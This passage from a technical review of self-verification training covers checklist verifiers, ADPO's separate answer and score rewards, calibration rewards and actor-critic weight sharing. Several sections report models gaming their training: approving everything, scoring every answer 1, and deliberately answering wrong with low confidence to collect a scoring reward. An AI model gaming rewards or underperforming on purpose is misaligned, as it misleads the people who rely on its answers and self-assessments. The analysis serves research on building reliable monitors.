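They also made the checklist reward less noisy by having the verifier vote several times on each item. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes. If s is the share of items that pass, the response earns 1 when s = 1 and βs otherwise, where β scales the partial credit. Repeated voting mainly removes random errors. Suppose the verifier votes eight times on an item that the response fails. If each vote has a 40% chance of being yes, the item passes only about 5% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it passes about 96% of the time, slightly more often than with a single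 vote.

**Labelled examples.** Each example contains a prompt, a response, a checklist item and a label ℓ, which is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. The model judges the item and earns

R_ver = 1 if v = ℓ, and 0 otherwise

so approving a failed item earns nothing. The "gold" examples have known labels and come from a fixed collection. They give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on its current opinions.

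**Replayed examples** come from the policy's responses during the run, so they include the kinds of mistake it is currently making. They use the same reward, but their labels come from the verifier's own votes. An item with at least 75% yes votes is labeled 1, one with at most 37.5% is labeled 0, and training leaves out the rest. With three votes on a failed item, one mistaken yes still gives the correct label, so training discourages the mistake, but three mistaken yeses give the wrong label, so training reinforces them. Chen and Pan's image judge, which also retrained on its own labels, agreed less and less with outside judges over successive rounds, so the gold examples are probably an important safeguard here.

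*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* avoids this weakness by labelling every solution against a reference answer. The reference also determines the reward for solving the problem, so the model can't increase its reward by judging its solutions more generously. This can't be done for tasks without a reference answer, which Soft-SVeRL is meant for.

**The penalty on approval.** For response i and item k, let p_ik be the share of yes votes. The penalty applies to the set

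S = {(i, k) : p_ik > 0 and s_i < 1}

which contains every item with at least one yes vote in a response that fell short of full marks. J_part is the average share of yes votes in S, and subtracting it pushes that share down.

Dash and colleagues motivate the penalty with a formula for the best policy when training rewards high scores but also discourages moving far from a reference model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/κ)

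Here κ sets how strongly the policy must stay close to the reference. Suppose the verifier's weights should make this policy likely to produce a set of known good responses. The gradient is then

(1/κ) (E_good[∇R] − E_policy[∇R])

Following it raises the scores of good responses and lowers the scores of the policy's own responses. If the verifier raises every score by the same amount, the two parts cancel, so there is no gain. The penalty loosely approximates the part that lowers scores. The approximation is loose because the penalty covers only selected items and because the training runs didn't include the pressure to stay near a reference model that the formula assumes.

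The choice of items also has two drawbacks. First, the penalty can discourage correct approvals. In the Paris example, the verifier might correctly approve the bullet points and the mention of Paris and correctly reject the use of "travel". Because the response falls short of full marks, the penalty discourages both approvals. Second, if the verifier approves every item, S is empty and the penalty disappears. The penalty can therefore slow a drift towards approving everything, but the gold examples would have to reverse a complete collapse.

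Dash and colleagues compared four versions:

| Labelled data | Votes per item | Penalty weight λ_p | IFEval accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3 | 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Gold | 3 | 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Gold and replay | 3 | 0.1 | 76.3% |
| Gold and replay | 8 | 0.1 | 77.0% |

All four versions scored above the starting 73.9%, and the lighter penalty did better, as expected if a heavy penalty suppresses correct approvals. But the differences between versions are small. One percentage point is about five of the 541 prompts, and the paper reports the best run from several learning rates for each setting. Every version included both gold examples and the penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether either would have been enough alone.

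The short runs are a bigger limitation. The stabilised versions trained for 100 steps, while the reported 19-point fall took 400, so it is unclear whether the stabilisers prevent the collapse or only delay it. In Cohere's summary of the work, Dash and colleagues also caution against comparing these scores directly with those from the 500-step runs that used external verifiers. The nearest available comparison is at step 200, when the external-verifier runs had reached 82.4% and 84.0%.

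Rentschler and Roberts tested a lighter use of labels over a longer run. They showed the judge the correct answer for a fraction of the training prompts, which made its reward more reliable on those prompts, but they didn't train its verdicts. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%.

Such a small fraction may have been enough because the reward was a log-probability. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being right, the reward is about −6.9. If this happens on 1% of prompts, the average penalty across all prompts is about 0.07. Raising the judge's approval from 90% to 99% on an ordinary prompt adds only about 0.10 to the reward, so even rare checks could offset much of the benefit of writing more convincing wrong answers.

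## Separate gradients for the answer and for its score

Most of the self-grading runs that went wrong rewarded the policy for approving its own answers. A developer can remove that incentive by using reference answers to set separate rewards for answering correctly and for scoring the answer accurately. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In their method, ADPO, one network writes both the answer and its score, but each receives separate credit.

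After training, the score is useful for choosing among answers. The model attempts the same question several times, and the software keeps the highest-scoring answer, a procedure called best-of-N. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems with pictures (MathVista), finding the object that a description refers to (ReasonSeg) and choosing the next action on a phone screen (AndroidControl).

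### Two rewards and two masks

For each question, the model writes eight attempts, each ending in an answer followed by a score s between 0 and 1. Training then goes through four steps:

1. A program compares each answer with the reference and assigns an answer reward, R^a. In mathematics this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For finding objects, it is the overlap between the predicted region and the true one.
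2. Each score earns a ranking reward, R^p. The software compares the attempt with every attempt in the group that had the opposite result, and R^p is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. For finding objects, it compares attempts whose overlaps differ by more than a set margin.
3. The software computes a separate advantage from each reward and divides it by the standard deviation of that reward in the group. This gives A^a for the answer and A^p for the score.
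4. Two masks, which are lists of ones and zeros over the words of the attempt, decide which advantage applies where. The answer and any reasoning before it get A^a, and the score gets A^p.

Leaving out the averaging over words, the limits on large updates and a penalty for moving far from the original model, the gradient is

∇J = E[ A^a ∇ log π(answer | question) + A^p ∇ log π(score | question, answer) ]

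The alternative is to add R^a and R^p together and apply a single advantage to the whole attempt. A group of four attempts at one mathematics problem shows the difference:

| Attempt | Correct? | Score | R^a | R^p | A^a, for the answer | A^p, for the score | Single advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 | +1.73 | 0 | +1.26 |
| B | No | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.82 | −0.98 |
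| C | No | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.82 | −0.98 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.63 | +0.70 |

Attempt D is wrong, and its score of 0.1 is rightly the lowest. ADPO makes D's answer less probable and a score of 0.1 after that answer more probable. The summed reward makes both more probable, so the model learns to repeat a wrong answer because it scored that answer accurately.

Attempt A has the opposite problem. Its answer is right, but its score of 0.6 is lower than the scores of two wrong answers. The summed reward still reinforces that score because the reward for the correct answer is so large. ADPO neither encourages nor discourages that score in this group.

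Qiu and colleagues also describe the ranking reward as a comparison with the average score of the opposite group. That version would give A the full reward, since the wrong answers average 0.57. The figures above use their formula, which compares pairs.

### Why nearly every score reached 1

Before settling on the ranking reward, Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler one. It used fixed thresholds and gave a reward of 1 for a high score on a correct answer or a low score on a wrong one. Within 17 training steps, the model was giving nearly all its answers a score of 1, right or wrong.

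The mix of examples caused this. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and the model can recognise 70% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. It would receive an average reward of 0.7 for judging each answer on its merits, but 0.8 for writing 1 every time. In the actual run, more than 80% of the attempts that received the scoring reward had correct answers, and better answering would increase the imbalance.

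The result looks like the always-yes collapse in Cohere's self-grading run, but here the labels were correct and nobody rewarded approval itself. The monitor trained on the policy's answers, and too few of them were failures.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the collapse is inescapable because identical scores receive identical rewards, which leaves no advantage to learn from. But that reasoning holds only when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. In a mixed group, a score of 1 still gets the reward after a correct answer and nothing after a wrong one, so some gradient should remain. Their own later results also suggest that the collapse was incomplete. On AndroidControl, the model trained with the simple reward ended with an AUROC of 0.609, which is weak but better than chance.

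A model that writes a score of 1 every time gets no ranking reward, because tied scores don't count as correctly ordered. But when all the rewards in a group are zero, the scores get no gradient, so the model has to sample some different scores by chance before it can learn.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* balances its verification data instead. The batches contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that approves everything is right only half the time. They also leave out problems on which every sampled solution was wrong.

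Balancing the data and ranking the answers affect leniency differently. The ranking reward can't discourage a general rise in scores, because the order stays the same. A model that gives 0.99 to correct answers and 0.98 to wrong ones gets the full reward. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are relative and not calibrated probabilities, and they report only measures of ranking. Relative scores are enough for choosing the best of several attempts, but ranking measures don't show how lenient the model is.

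### Failing on purpose

Qiu and colleagues report a different failure when they added the two rewards together. The model learned to give an obviously wrong answer and a very low score for it, which earned the scoring reward because the failure was easy to predict.

Here the policy helped the monitor's objective by writing bad answers that were easy to reject, which is the reverse of a lenient monitor helping the policy's objective by approving bad answers. The monitor could therefore appear to improve on the policy's latest answers without getting any better, which is another reason to test it on a fixed set.

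The exploit can work because the summed reward gives the model no reason to get an answer right if it is going to score that answer lowest. This is true even though, with right-or-wrong answers and equal weights, a correct attempt always has a higher total reward than a wrong one in the same group. Attempt D earned 0 for its answer and 1 for its score, for a total of 1. If D had been correct with the same score of 0.1, its total would still have been 1, because it would have earned 1 for its answer and 0 for its score, as both remaining wrong answers had higher scores.

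Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking, and work out which rewards invite it when a model states its confidence c in an answer. One family of rewards uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result:

- a correct answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)²
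- a wrong answer earns −kc²

The constant k sets the weight of calibration in the reward. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). For a question with p = 0.25, this is 0.06 when k = 1 and −0.125 when k = 2. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets a reward of about 0, so failing this question on purpose gives a higher expected reward when k = 2 but not when k = 1.

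Adding rewards can therefore work. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that a reward for correctness plus a bounded scoring rule such as the Brier score can encourage both accuracy and honest confidence, provided that correctness has enough weight. Tan and colleagues derive a more general condition. Honest confidence must maximise the expected reward, and as confidence approaches zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), on agents that use tools, describes the same "safe failure" loophole and closes it by ensuring that every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Tan and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover ADPO's ranking reward, which depends on the other attempts in the group, but the tie in the example shows that the simple sum provides little protection.

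Tan and colleagues also report that models selectively exploited such rewards on practical datasets. The problem is harder to see in ADPO's own results. Qiu and colleagues say the exploit severely damaged the answers, but the accuracy of the model trained on the sum was only 0.9 percentage points lower than that of the ADPO-trained model on MathVista and 1.3 points lower on ReasonSeg. On AndroidControl, it did 0.1 points better. A correct click there could earn 2 points for its type and position, compared with at most 1 for ranking, which may have weakened the incentive to fail on purpose.

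The discrimination results don't fit the exploit well either. Deliberate failures with low scores should raise AUROC, but the model trained on the sum had a lower AUROC on all three tasks. Misplaced credit explains this better. As with attempt A, the summed reward reinforces whatever score follows a correct answer, even one that is too low.

### What the ranking reward and the separate advantages added

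Qiu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. One comparison replaced the ranking reward with the simple threshold reward. The other kept the ranking reward but added it to the answer reward and used a single advantage.

| Task and measure | Threshold reward | Summed rewards | Full ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, AUROC | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| MathVista, average precision | 0.640 | 0.618 | 0.653 |
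| ReasonSeg, AUROC | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.672 |
| ReasonSeg, average precision | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.804 |
| AndroidControl, AUROC | 0.609 | 0.542 | 0.727 |
| AndroidControl, average precision | 0.765 | 0.715 | 0.841 |

Average precision also measures ranking, and is high when correct answers come near the top of a list sorted by score. Its chance level, unlike AUROC's, is the share of answers that are correct. About 62% of ADPO's MathVista answers were correct, so an average precision of 0.653 is only slightly better than chance.

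The ranking reward raised AUROC by 0.013, 0.036 and 0.118 on the three tasks, and average precision by at most 0.076. In their discussion, Qiu and colleagues credit the reward with improvements of up to 0.19 in both measures, but the gains in their detailed results are smaller. The figure of 0.19 matches the effect of separating the advantages, which raised AUROC by 0.018, 0.031 and 0.185, and average precision by up to 0.126.

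The same comparison produced the paper's headline relative gain of 34.1%, the largest of the three. On AndroidControl, AUROC rose from 0.542 with the summed reward to 0.727 with separate advantages. The baseline is therefore a weakened version of ADPO that ranked answers only slightly better than chance, not the original model or a separately trained verifier.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, because switching from the summed reward to ADPO changes both how the advantages are calculated and which words receive them. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues would have needed another run that calculated the two advantages separately but applied both to the whole attempt.

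The scores did help to choose answers. On AndroidControl, choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts raised the success rate from 70.9% to 72.7%, compared with 71.3% for choosing the most common answer. On MathVista, the same procedure raised accuracy from 62.4% to 65.0%, compared with 64.0% for the most common answer. The MathVista gain is surprising for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.522. If the AUROC pools answers to different questions, it could understate how well the monitor ranks answers to the same question, which is all that best-of-N requires.

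Qiu and colleagues also used ADPO's scores to choose among answers written by other models, which helps to rule out the possibility that ADPO had only made its own failures easier to spot. With eight AndroidControl attempts from the original model, ADPO's choices succeeded 64.7% of the time and the original model's own choices 54.3%, so the monitor had improved on this task. It had not improved on MathVista, where ADPO's choices from the original model's answers were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original model's choices.

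Learning to score did little harm to the model's answers. On all the benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy with ADPO was within about one percentage point of accuracy with ordinary training. ADPO training took about 10% longer. Answering and scoring a MathVista problem took 2.6 seconds with one model, compared with 5.6 seconds when a separate copy was the judge.

### The weights are still shared

Masks determine which words get credit for which reward, but they don't divide the network. Both gradients still update the same weights, so learning to score can change the answers, and vice versa. The score also depends on the answer, and with no stop-gradient between them, the score's gradient passes back through the layers that read the answer. Of the routes of influence described earlier, ADPO removes the reward for approval but leaves open the shared weights and the use of the policy's outputs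 as training data.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the two gradients to conflict. If a model is overconfident but still tends to be more confident when it is right, training for accuracy raises its average confidence, because it makes the correct, higher-confidence answers more probable. Training for calibration lowers its confidence. The derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but better answers would raise that accuracy and narrow the gap between the two, so the real conflict may be weaker.

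Their solution also uses separate rewards and masks, but it trains the confidence to match how often the model is right. On five sets of mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters became as accurate as with ordinary training, while its expected calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Its accuracy was 4.3% better than with the summed reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, so a summed reward can be safe from deliberate failure and still lower accuracy somewhat. The masks may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also used the share of correct answers in each group as a steadier target for confidence.

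*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) compares joint and separate rewards within a monitor. Its models judge whether an image matches a prompt and, if it doesn't, draw a box around the error. Because the monitor does both jobs, the experiment tests how to combine two rewards, not whether a policy makes its monitor lenient.

In the joint version, the model was rewarded for a box only if its verdict was also right, so it learned to locate errors only from the bad images it had already rejected. If it rejects 60% of them, the average gradient for drawing boxes is 60% as large as it would be without this condition, and its signal-to-noise ratio is at most 60% as high. For the separate version, Zhang and colleagues duplicated the bad images and used the copies only to train the model to draw boxes.

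| Model and measure | Before training | Joint rewards | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B, verdict score | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.668 |
| OmniVerifier 7B, errors located in real images | 26.5% | 49.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, verdict score | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, errors located in real images | 32.5% | 60.5% | 72.5% |

The verdict score is the overall result on ViVerBench, a test of judgments about images. Separate rewards greatly improved the boxes, as expected from the argument about gradients, but barely improved the verdicts. The advantage remained when both versions used the same batch size.

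Separate rewards didn't keep the tasks from affecting each other. After separate training, OmniVerifier 7B's score for judging counts rose from 0.527 to 0.710, probably because counting uses the same skill as locating objects. Its score on robotics fell from 0.728 to 0.589, slightly lower than with joint training. The average across subjects doesn't show these changes, so a developer who trains a monitor this way would need to check each kind of failure separately.

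Training can also separate the two jobs in time. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, from February 2026, compares four schedules on mathematics problems: training only on solving, training on both jobs in every step, learning to verify before learning to solve, and alternating between blocks of the two. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was:

| Model size | Solving only | Both in every step | Verifying first | Alternating |
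|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best at every size, although the same weights learned both jobs. The differences are small, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse on two of the six benchmarks when it alternated than when it trained only on solving. The comparison suggests that how developers combine the updates matters even if they don't separate the weights.

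These figures measure the policy. To measure the monitor, the researchers asked models to judge solutions written by another model. Training only on solving changed the accuracy of these judgments by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points for the three sizes, from smallest to largest, so it could make the monitor better or worse. Training only on verifying raised accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The researchers don't report this test for the models trained on both tasks, so it is unclear whether alternating also produced a better monitor.

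## Shared, separate and frozen critics in reinforcement learning

Long before language models graded their own answers, reinforcement-learning researchers had to decide whether a policy and its monitor should share weights. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates either V(s), the expected total reward from situation s onwards, or Q(s, a), the expected total if the policy first takes action a. Both discount later rewards by a factor γ, usually slightly below 1.

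Waiting for the end of every attempt would make learning slow, so many methods train Q(s, a) towards a target that includes another of the critic's estimates:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the next reward, s′ the next situation and a′ the action that the policy takes there. The policy then learns from the critic. Some methods use the critic mainly as a baseline, while others train the policy to take the actions the critic rates highest, which gives the critic's errors much more influence.

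### Why the chosen action looks too good

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic's estimate for each action is unbiased, but if the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average, because it has the largest of the ten errors. The average overestimate would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

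The training target then passes the overestimate back to earlier situations. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, every situation offers ten actions, and each round of training adds fresh errors of the same size. The average overestimate B settles where B = γ(B + 1.54). At γ = 0.9, B is about 14, although every true value is 0. Real critics usually overestimate less, because when the policy tries an overrated action, the reward is lower than predicted, which corrects the estimate. This correction doesn't happen when the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience.

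The critic's estimates are biased upward because the policy selects the actions for which the critic's errors are most favourable, so giving the critic separate weights doesn't remove the bias. This differs from the leniency of a monitor that shares an approval objective with its policy, because the critic's loss penalises overestimates as much as underestimates.

One early remedy is the target network, a copy of the critic that supplies Q(s′, a′) while the main critic trains. Its weights stay fixed for a while or slowly follow the main critic's. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Functional Critic Modeling for Provably Convergent Off-Policy Actor-Critic* that most successful off-policy methods, which reuse experience from earlier policies, train with target networks. The copy makes learning more stable because the target no longer shifts with every update. However, it doesn't stop the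 policy from picking actions the critic overrates, and the correct values still change whenever the policy does.

TD3, an algorithm from 2018, addresses the overestimate more directly by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the target. In the example with ten actions, if the policy chooses actions using the first critic and the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, the lower estimate averages about −0.05, a slight underestimate. If both critics made exactly the same errors, the lower estimate would still average 1.54. Real pairs probably fall in between, because both critics learn from the same experience and targets.

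Taking the minimum is still common in robot control and similar problems. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, add a penalty for disagreement between the critics:

target = r + γ (Q_min − α σ_Q)

Q_min is the lowest estimate, σ_Q is the standard deviation of the estimates, and α sets the size of the penalty. On six simulated movement tasks, the best setting raised average returns by 18.5% over TD3 and by 18.8% over SAC, another widely used actor-critic method. Higher returns are only indirect evidence that the critics became less biased. The penalty also can't detect an error that all the critics share, because their estimates would agree.

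Many developers of language models have instead dropped the critic and use GRPO, as Cohere did in its self-grading run. GRPO averages the rewards of a group of answers to get its baseline, so developers don't have to train a second large model, but the policy has to generate more answers.

### Interference in a shared network

Training a critic that shares weights with the policy can also harm the policy as a side effect. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (*Phasic Policy Gradient*, 2020) studied this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. They started with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, using one network for both the policy and the critic.

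Simply using two networks made PPO much worse on these games. The policy's own gradient is noisy, so learning useful features from images is hard without the gradient from value prediction. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) therefore alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the policy and critic train in separate networks.
2. In the auxiliary phase, after 32 rounds of policy training, the policy network also learns to predict values through an extra head. A penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase.

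The extra head exists only to improve the policy's features. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game, but its performance dropped when the auxiliary phases came too often, which suggests that they still disturbed the policy.

Separating the updates also showed that the policy and critic need different amounts of training. PPO worked best with three passes over each batch of experience, while PPG's policy needed only one. The extra passes had apparently helped PPO by training its critic.

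Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version. During the policy phase, a stop-gradient kept the critic's loss from changing the shared layers, while during the auxiliary phase the gradient flowed through the whole network. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks. Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the critic would learn poorly if its gradient didn't reach the shared layers during the policy phase, but they saw no major problem, probably because the critic could catch up in the auxiliary phase. The stop-gradient protected the policy from the critic's updates, but it didn't address the main concern with self-grading, which is protecting the monitor from the policy. Policy updates could still change the features that the critic read.

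### When a better critic makes a worse policy

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another problem with sharing. In the Procgen game Ninja, two levels can start with equivalent scenes in which the best move is to go right, although one level takes 24 steps to finish and the other takes 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount of 0.999 per step, the starting positions have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. The opening scene doesn't show the rest of the level, so to predict these values the critic has to recognise the level, perhaps by the colour of its background. If the policy shares the critic's features, it may come to depend on the background too and then do badly on new levels.

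DAAC gives the critic its own network and keeps value gradients out of the policy network. To replace the lost training signal, the policy network learns to predict the advantage of each action, which depends less on the length of the level than the value does. IDAAC adds a network trained to identify which of two observations from the same attempt came first, and trains the policy's features to make this impossible.

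The agents trained on 200 levels of each game. In these scores, which average over all 16 games, PPO's result is 100:

| Method | When value prediction trains the policy network | Training levels | All levels, mostly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Throughout | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | In separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Never | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Never | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Raileanu and Fergus say their methods beat every alternative on both training and new levels, but their figures show PPG ahead on the training levels. Keeping value gradients out of the policy reduced performance somewhat on training levels and improved it on new ones. Nearly all of that improvement came with DAAC, since IDAAC's further gain of 1.4 points is well within the variation between runs.

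Separate critic weights were not enough to produce the improvement. In a test on four games, DAAC did better on new levels than a version that had a separate critic but still trained its policy network to predict values. It also did better than a version that predicted both values and advantages in one shared network.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels played new levels better but had less accurate critics. They take this as evidence that accurate value prediction harms a shared policy, but more levels would make memorising values harder and generalising easier even without that harm. Their comparison with DAAC is better evidence, because in a Ninja level they examined closely, DAAC combined accurate values with good play on new levels.

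### Removing a stop-gradient

An ablation in *FoAViS*, from October 2026, tests interference in the other direction, from the policy to a neighbouring task. The model has no critic, but its policy head, which chooses where to look, shares a memory and trunk with a head that classifies the image or labels its regions. Removing the stop-gradient on those shared features lowered performance on all four datasets:

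| Dataset and measure | With stop-gradient | Without | Without, smaller policy head | Without, policy kept more random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered MNIST, accuracy | 99.3% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.6% | 25.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| ADE20K, region overlap | 24.3% | 18.1% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| COCO-Stuff, region overlap | 24.9% | 17.9% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

The ImageNet comparison uses models halfway through the normal training schedule. After the first glimpse alone, the model without the stop-gradient was right 21.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the normal model. That glimpse is always at the centre of the image, so poor choices of where to look can't explain most of the drop on ImageNet.

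The policy's gradient seems to have damaged the shared layers because it was occasionally very large. The bound on its size for one sampled location includes the factor 1 − π, where π is the probability the policy gave that location. If the policy gives one location a probability of 99% and another 1%, the factor is 0.01 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so one sample of the second can contribute as much as 99 samples of the first. In the trained models, such rare samples made up at most 1.4% of all samples but contributed 34–55% of the summed gradient. The direction of the policy's gradient was essentially unrelated to that of the classifier's gradient.

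Using a much smaller policy head and keeping the policy's choices more random each recovered most of the lost performance on the three natural-image datasets without restoring the stop-gradient. Both changes spread the gradient more evenly. Reducing the weight of the policy loss tenfold only delayed the drop in the one run with this change. These results suggest that a policy's gradient can badly damage a neighbouring task even when the policy is not rewarded for doing so, but that sharing the gradient need not cause severe damage. *FoAViS* does not establish which property of the bursts causes the harm.

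### What freezing does to a critic

A developer could avoid all this interference by training the critic in advance and freezing it. But a critic's correct answer depends on the policy. For a prompt x with possible answers y,

V(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

The critic predicts V(x), which depends on the policy's probabilities π, while a judge of finished answers estimates R(x, y), which doesn't. If the coding agent's success rate on a bug rises from 20% to 80%, a critic that still predicts 20% is out of date, but whether a given patch fixes the bug doesn't depend on which version of the agent wrote it.

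The harm from an outdated critic depends on how it is used. A baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, however wrong it is, although it may make the updates noisier. Using the critic to rate unfinished work is riskier. Suppose an agent can start a repair in two ways, and initially completes it 60% of the time with the first and 30% with the second. Training then raises the second rate to 90%. A critic frozen before that training still favours the first approach, so it pushes the agent away from the one that now works better.

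*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen critic in this second way. Its method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains language models to write answers that people prefer. The usual procedure trains a reward model on rated answers and then trains a critic alongside the policy. DVPO uses the same ratings to train a single value model, which estimates how good a partial answer will be once complete. It then freezes the value model and uses its estimates as the advantages for training the policy.

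Policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with DVPO matched or beat those trained with standard methods on three tests of chat quality. DVPO also used 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why freezing the critic should be safe. First, they argue that training a critic from a fixed reward model adds no new information about what people prefer. That is true, but a critic also needs information about how the policy now tends to finish a partial answer, which the policy's new answers contain. Second, they argue that rewards hardly depend on the policy because an answer is equally good whichever policy writes it, which is true of finished answers but not of partial ones.

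They also prove that the frozen model and an online critic give nearly the same policy gradient under certain conditions, including that both closely approximate the current policy's values. For a frozen model, this assumption is the most likely to fail as the policy changes. Limiting how far the policy moves in each update helps, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

DVPO's design partly allows for this by giving the value model samples of the policy's behaviour on other questions. The model could then adjust its predictions without changing its weights, if the samples reveal the relevant differences. Huang and colleagues test the value model by converting its estimates into scores for whole answers and evaluating them on held-out ratings and reward-model benchmarks. These tests measure how well the model scores finished answers, and such scores are easier to keep accurate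 than predictions of what the latest policy will do next.

### A frozen critic with an up-to-date record

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, measured a frozen critic's accuracy while the policy was changing. Their model, V0, predicts whether a policy will answer a prompt correctly before it starts writing. Its input includes a record of the policy's successes and failures on other prompts:

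V0(x, C), where C = {(x₁, r₁), …, (x_N, r_N)}

Each r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the policy improves, the developer updates the record and leaves V0's weights unchanged. A frozen language model turns the prompts into lists of numbers, and an adapter trained in advance compresses them. TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, then compares the new prompt with the record.

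A model trained on records from many policies can lower its loss by learning only how often each policy succeeds. Suppose one policy solves 80% of prompts and another solves 20%. Predicting 0.8 for every prompt given to the first policy and 0.2 for every prompt given to the second yields an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5, but doesn't distinguish the prompts a policy will solve from those it won't. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares a solved prompt with an unsolved one from the same policy. Like ADPO's ranking reward, this loss doesn't change when all scores rise together, so they also keep the ordinary prediction loss to set the overall level.

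They tested V0 while three language models trained with GRPO. The comparisons were an ordinary critic that trained alongside the policy and a critic that they retrained at each step. AUROC here measures how well each one ranked the prompts in a group by whether the policy would succeed:

| Policy | Period | V0, frozen | Ordinary critic | Critic retrained at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | First epoch | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.769 |
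| | All epochs | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | First epoch | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
| | All epochs | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | First epoch | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.692 |
| | All epochs | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.701 |

V0's advantage over the ordinary critic was largest in the first epoch, as expected of a model that had already learned from other policies. Over the whole run, the advantage shrank to 0.006 for Qwen3-4B. V0's calibration error, which again ignores the direction of the errors, was lower than the ordinary critic's for two of the policies and the same for Qwen3-4B.

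These results support freezing a critic's weights if its input includes a current record of the policy's performance. With an old record, V0 would predict the success of an old policy. The record also has to come from real checks of the answers, because V0's own predictions would provide no independent evidence that the policy had changed.

V0 has a safer role than DVPO's value model because it helps decide how many answers to sample for each prompt, while separate checks supply the rewards. A follow-up, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), combines V0's predictions with a few sampled answers to form the baseline. In either case, the policy can't earn more reward by exploiting a prediction error, though a bad prediction could waste samples or make training noisier.

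Bai and colleagues also give the critic an input that identifies the policy it is evaluating, but their input is a representation of the policy itself, and they keep training the critic. They prove that learning converges in a simplified linear setting, where the critic already has suitable features of each policy. Their tests with neural networks cover only two control tasks.

Judges of finished answers don't need this information about the policy, so freezing them is easier to justify. They can still become less accurate when the policy starts producing unfamiliar work, as happened to Chen and Pan's frozen image judge. A judge that reads the policy's activations can also go out of date because the network's encoding changes. In both cases, the correct verdict on a saved answer stays the same, so a developer can reuse its label to test the judge. To test a critic on a saved prompt, the developer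 has to run the current policy on it again to get a new label. A monitor that predicts, halfway through a task, whether an agent will fail also needs new labels from the current policy.

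## Failure predictors trained outside the policy

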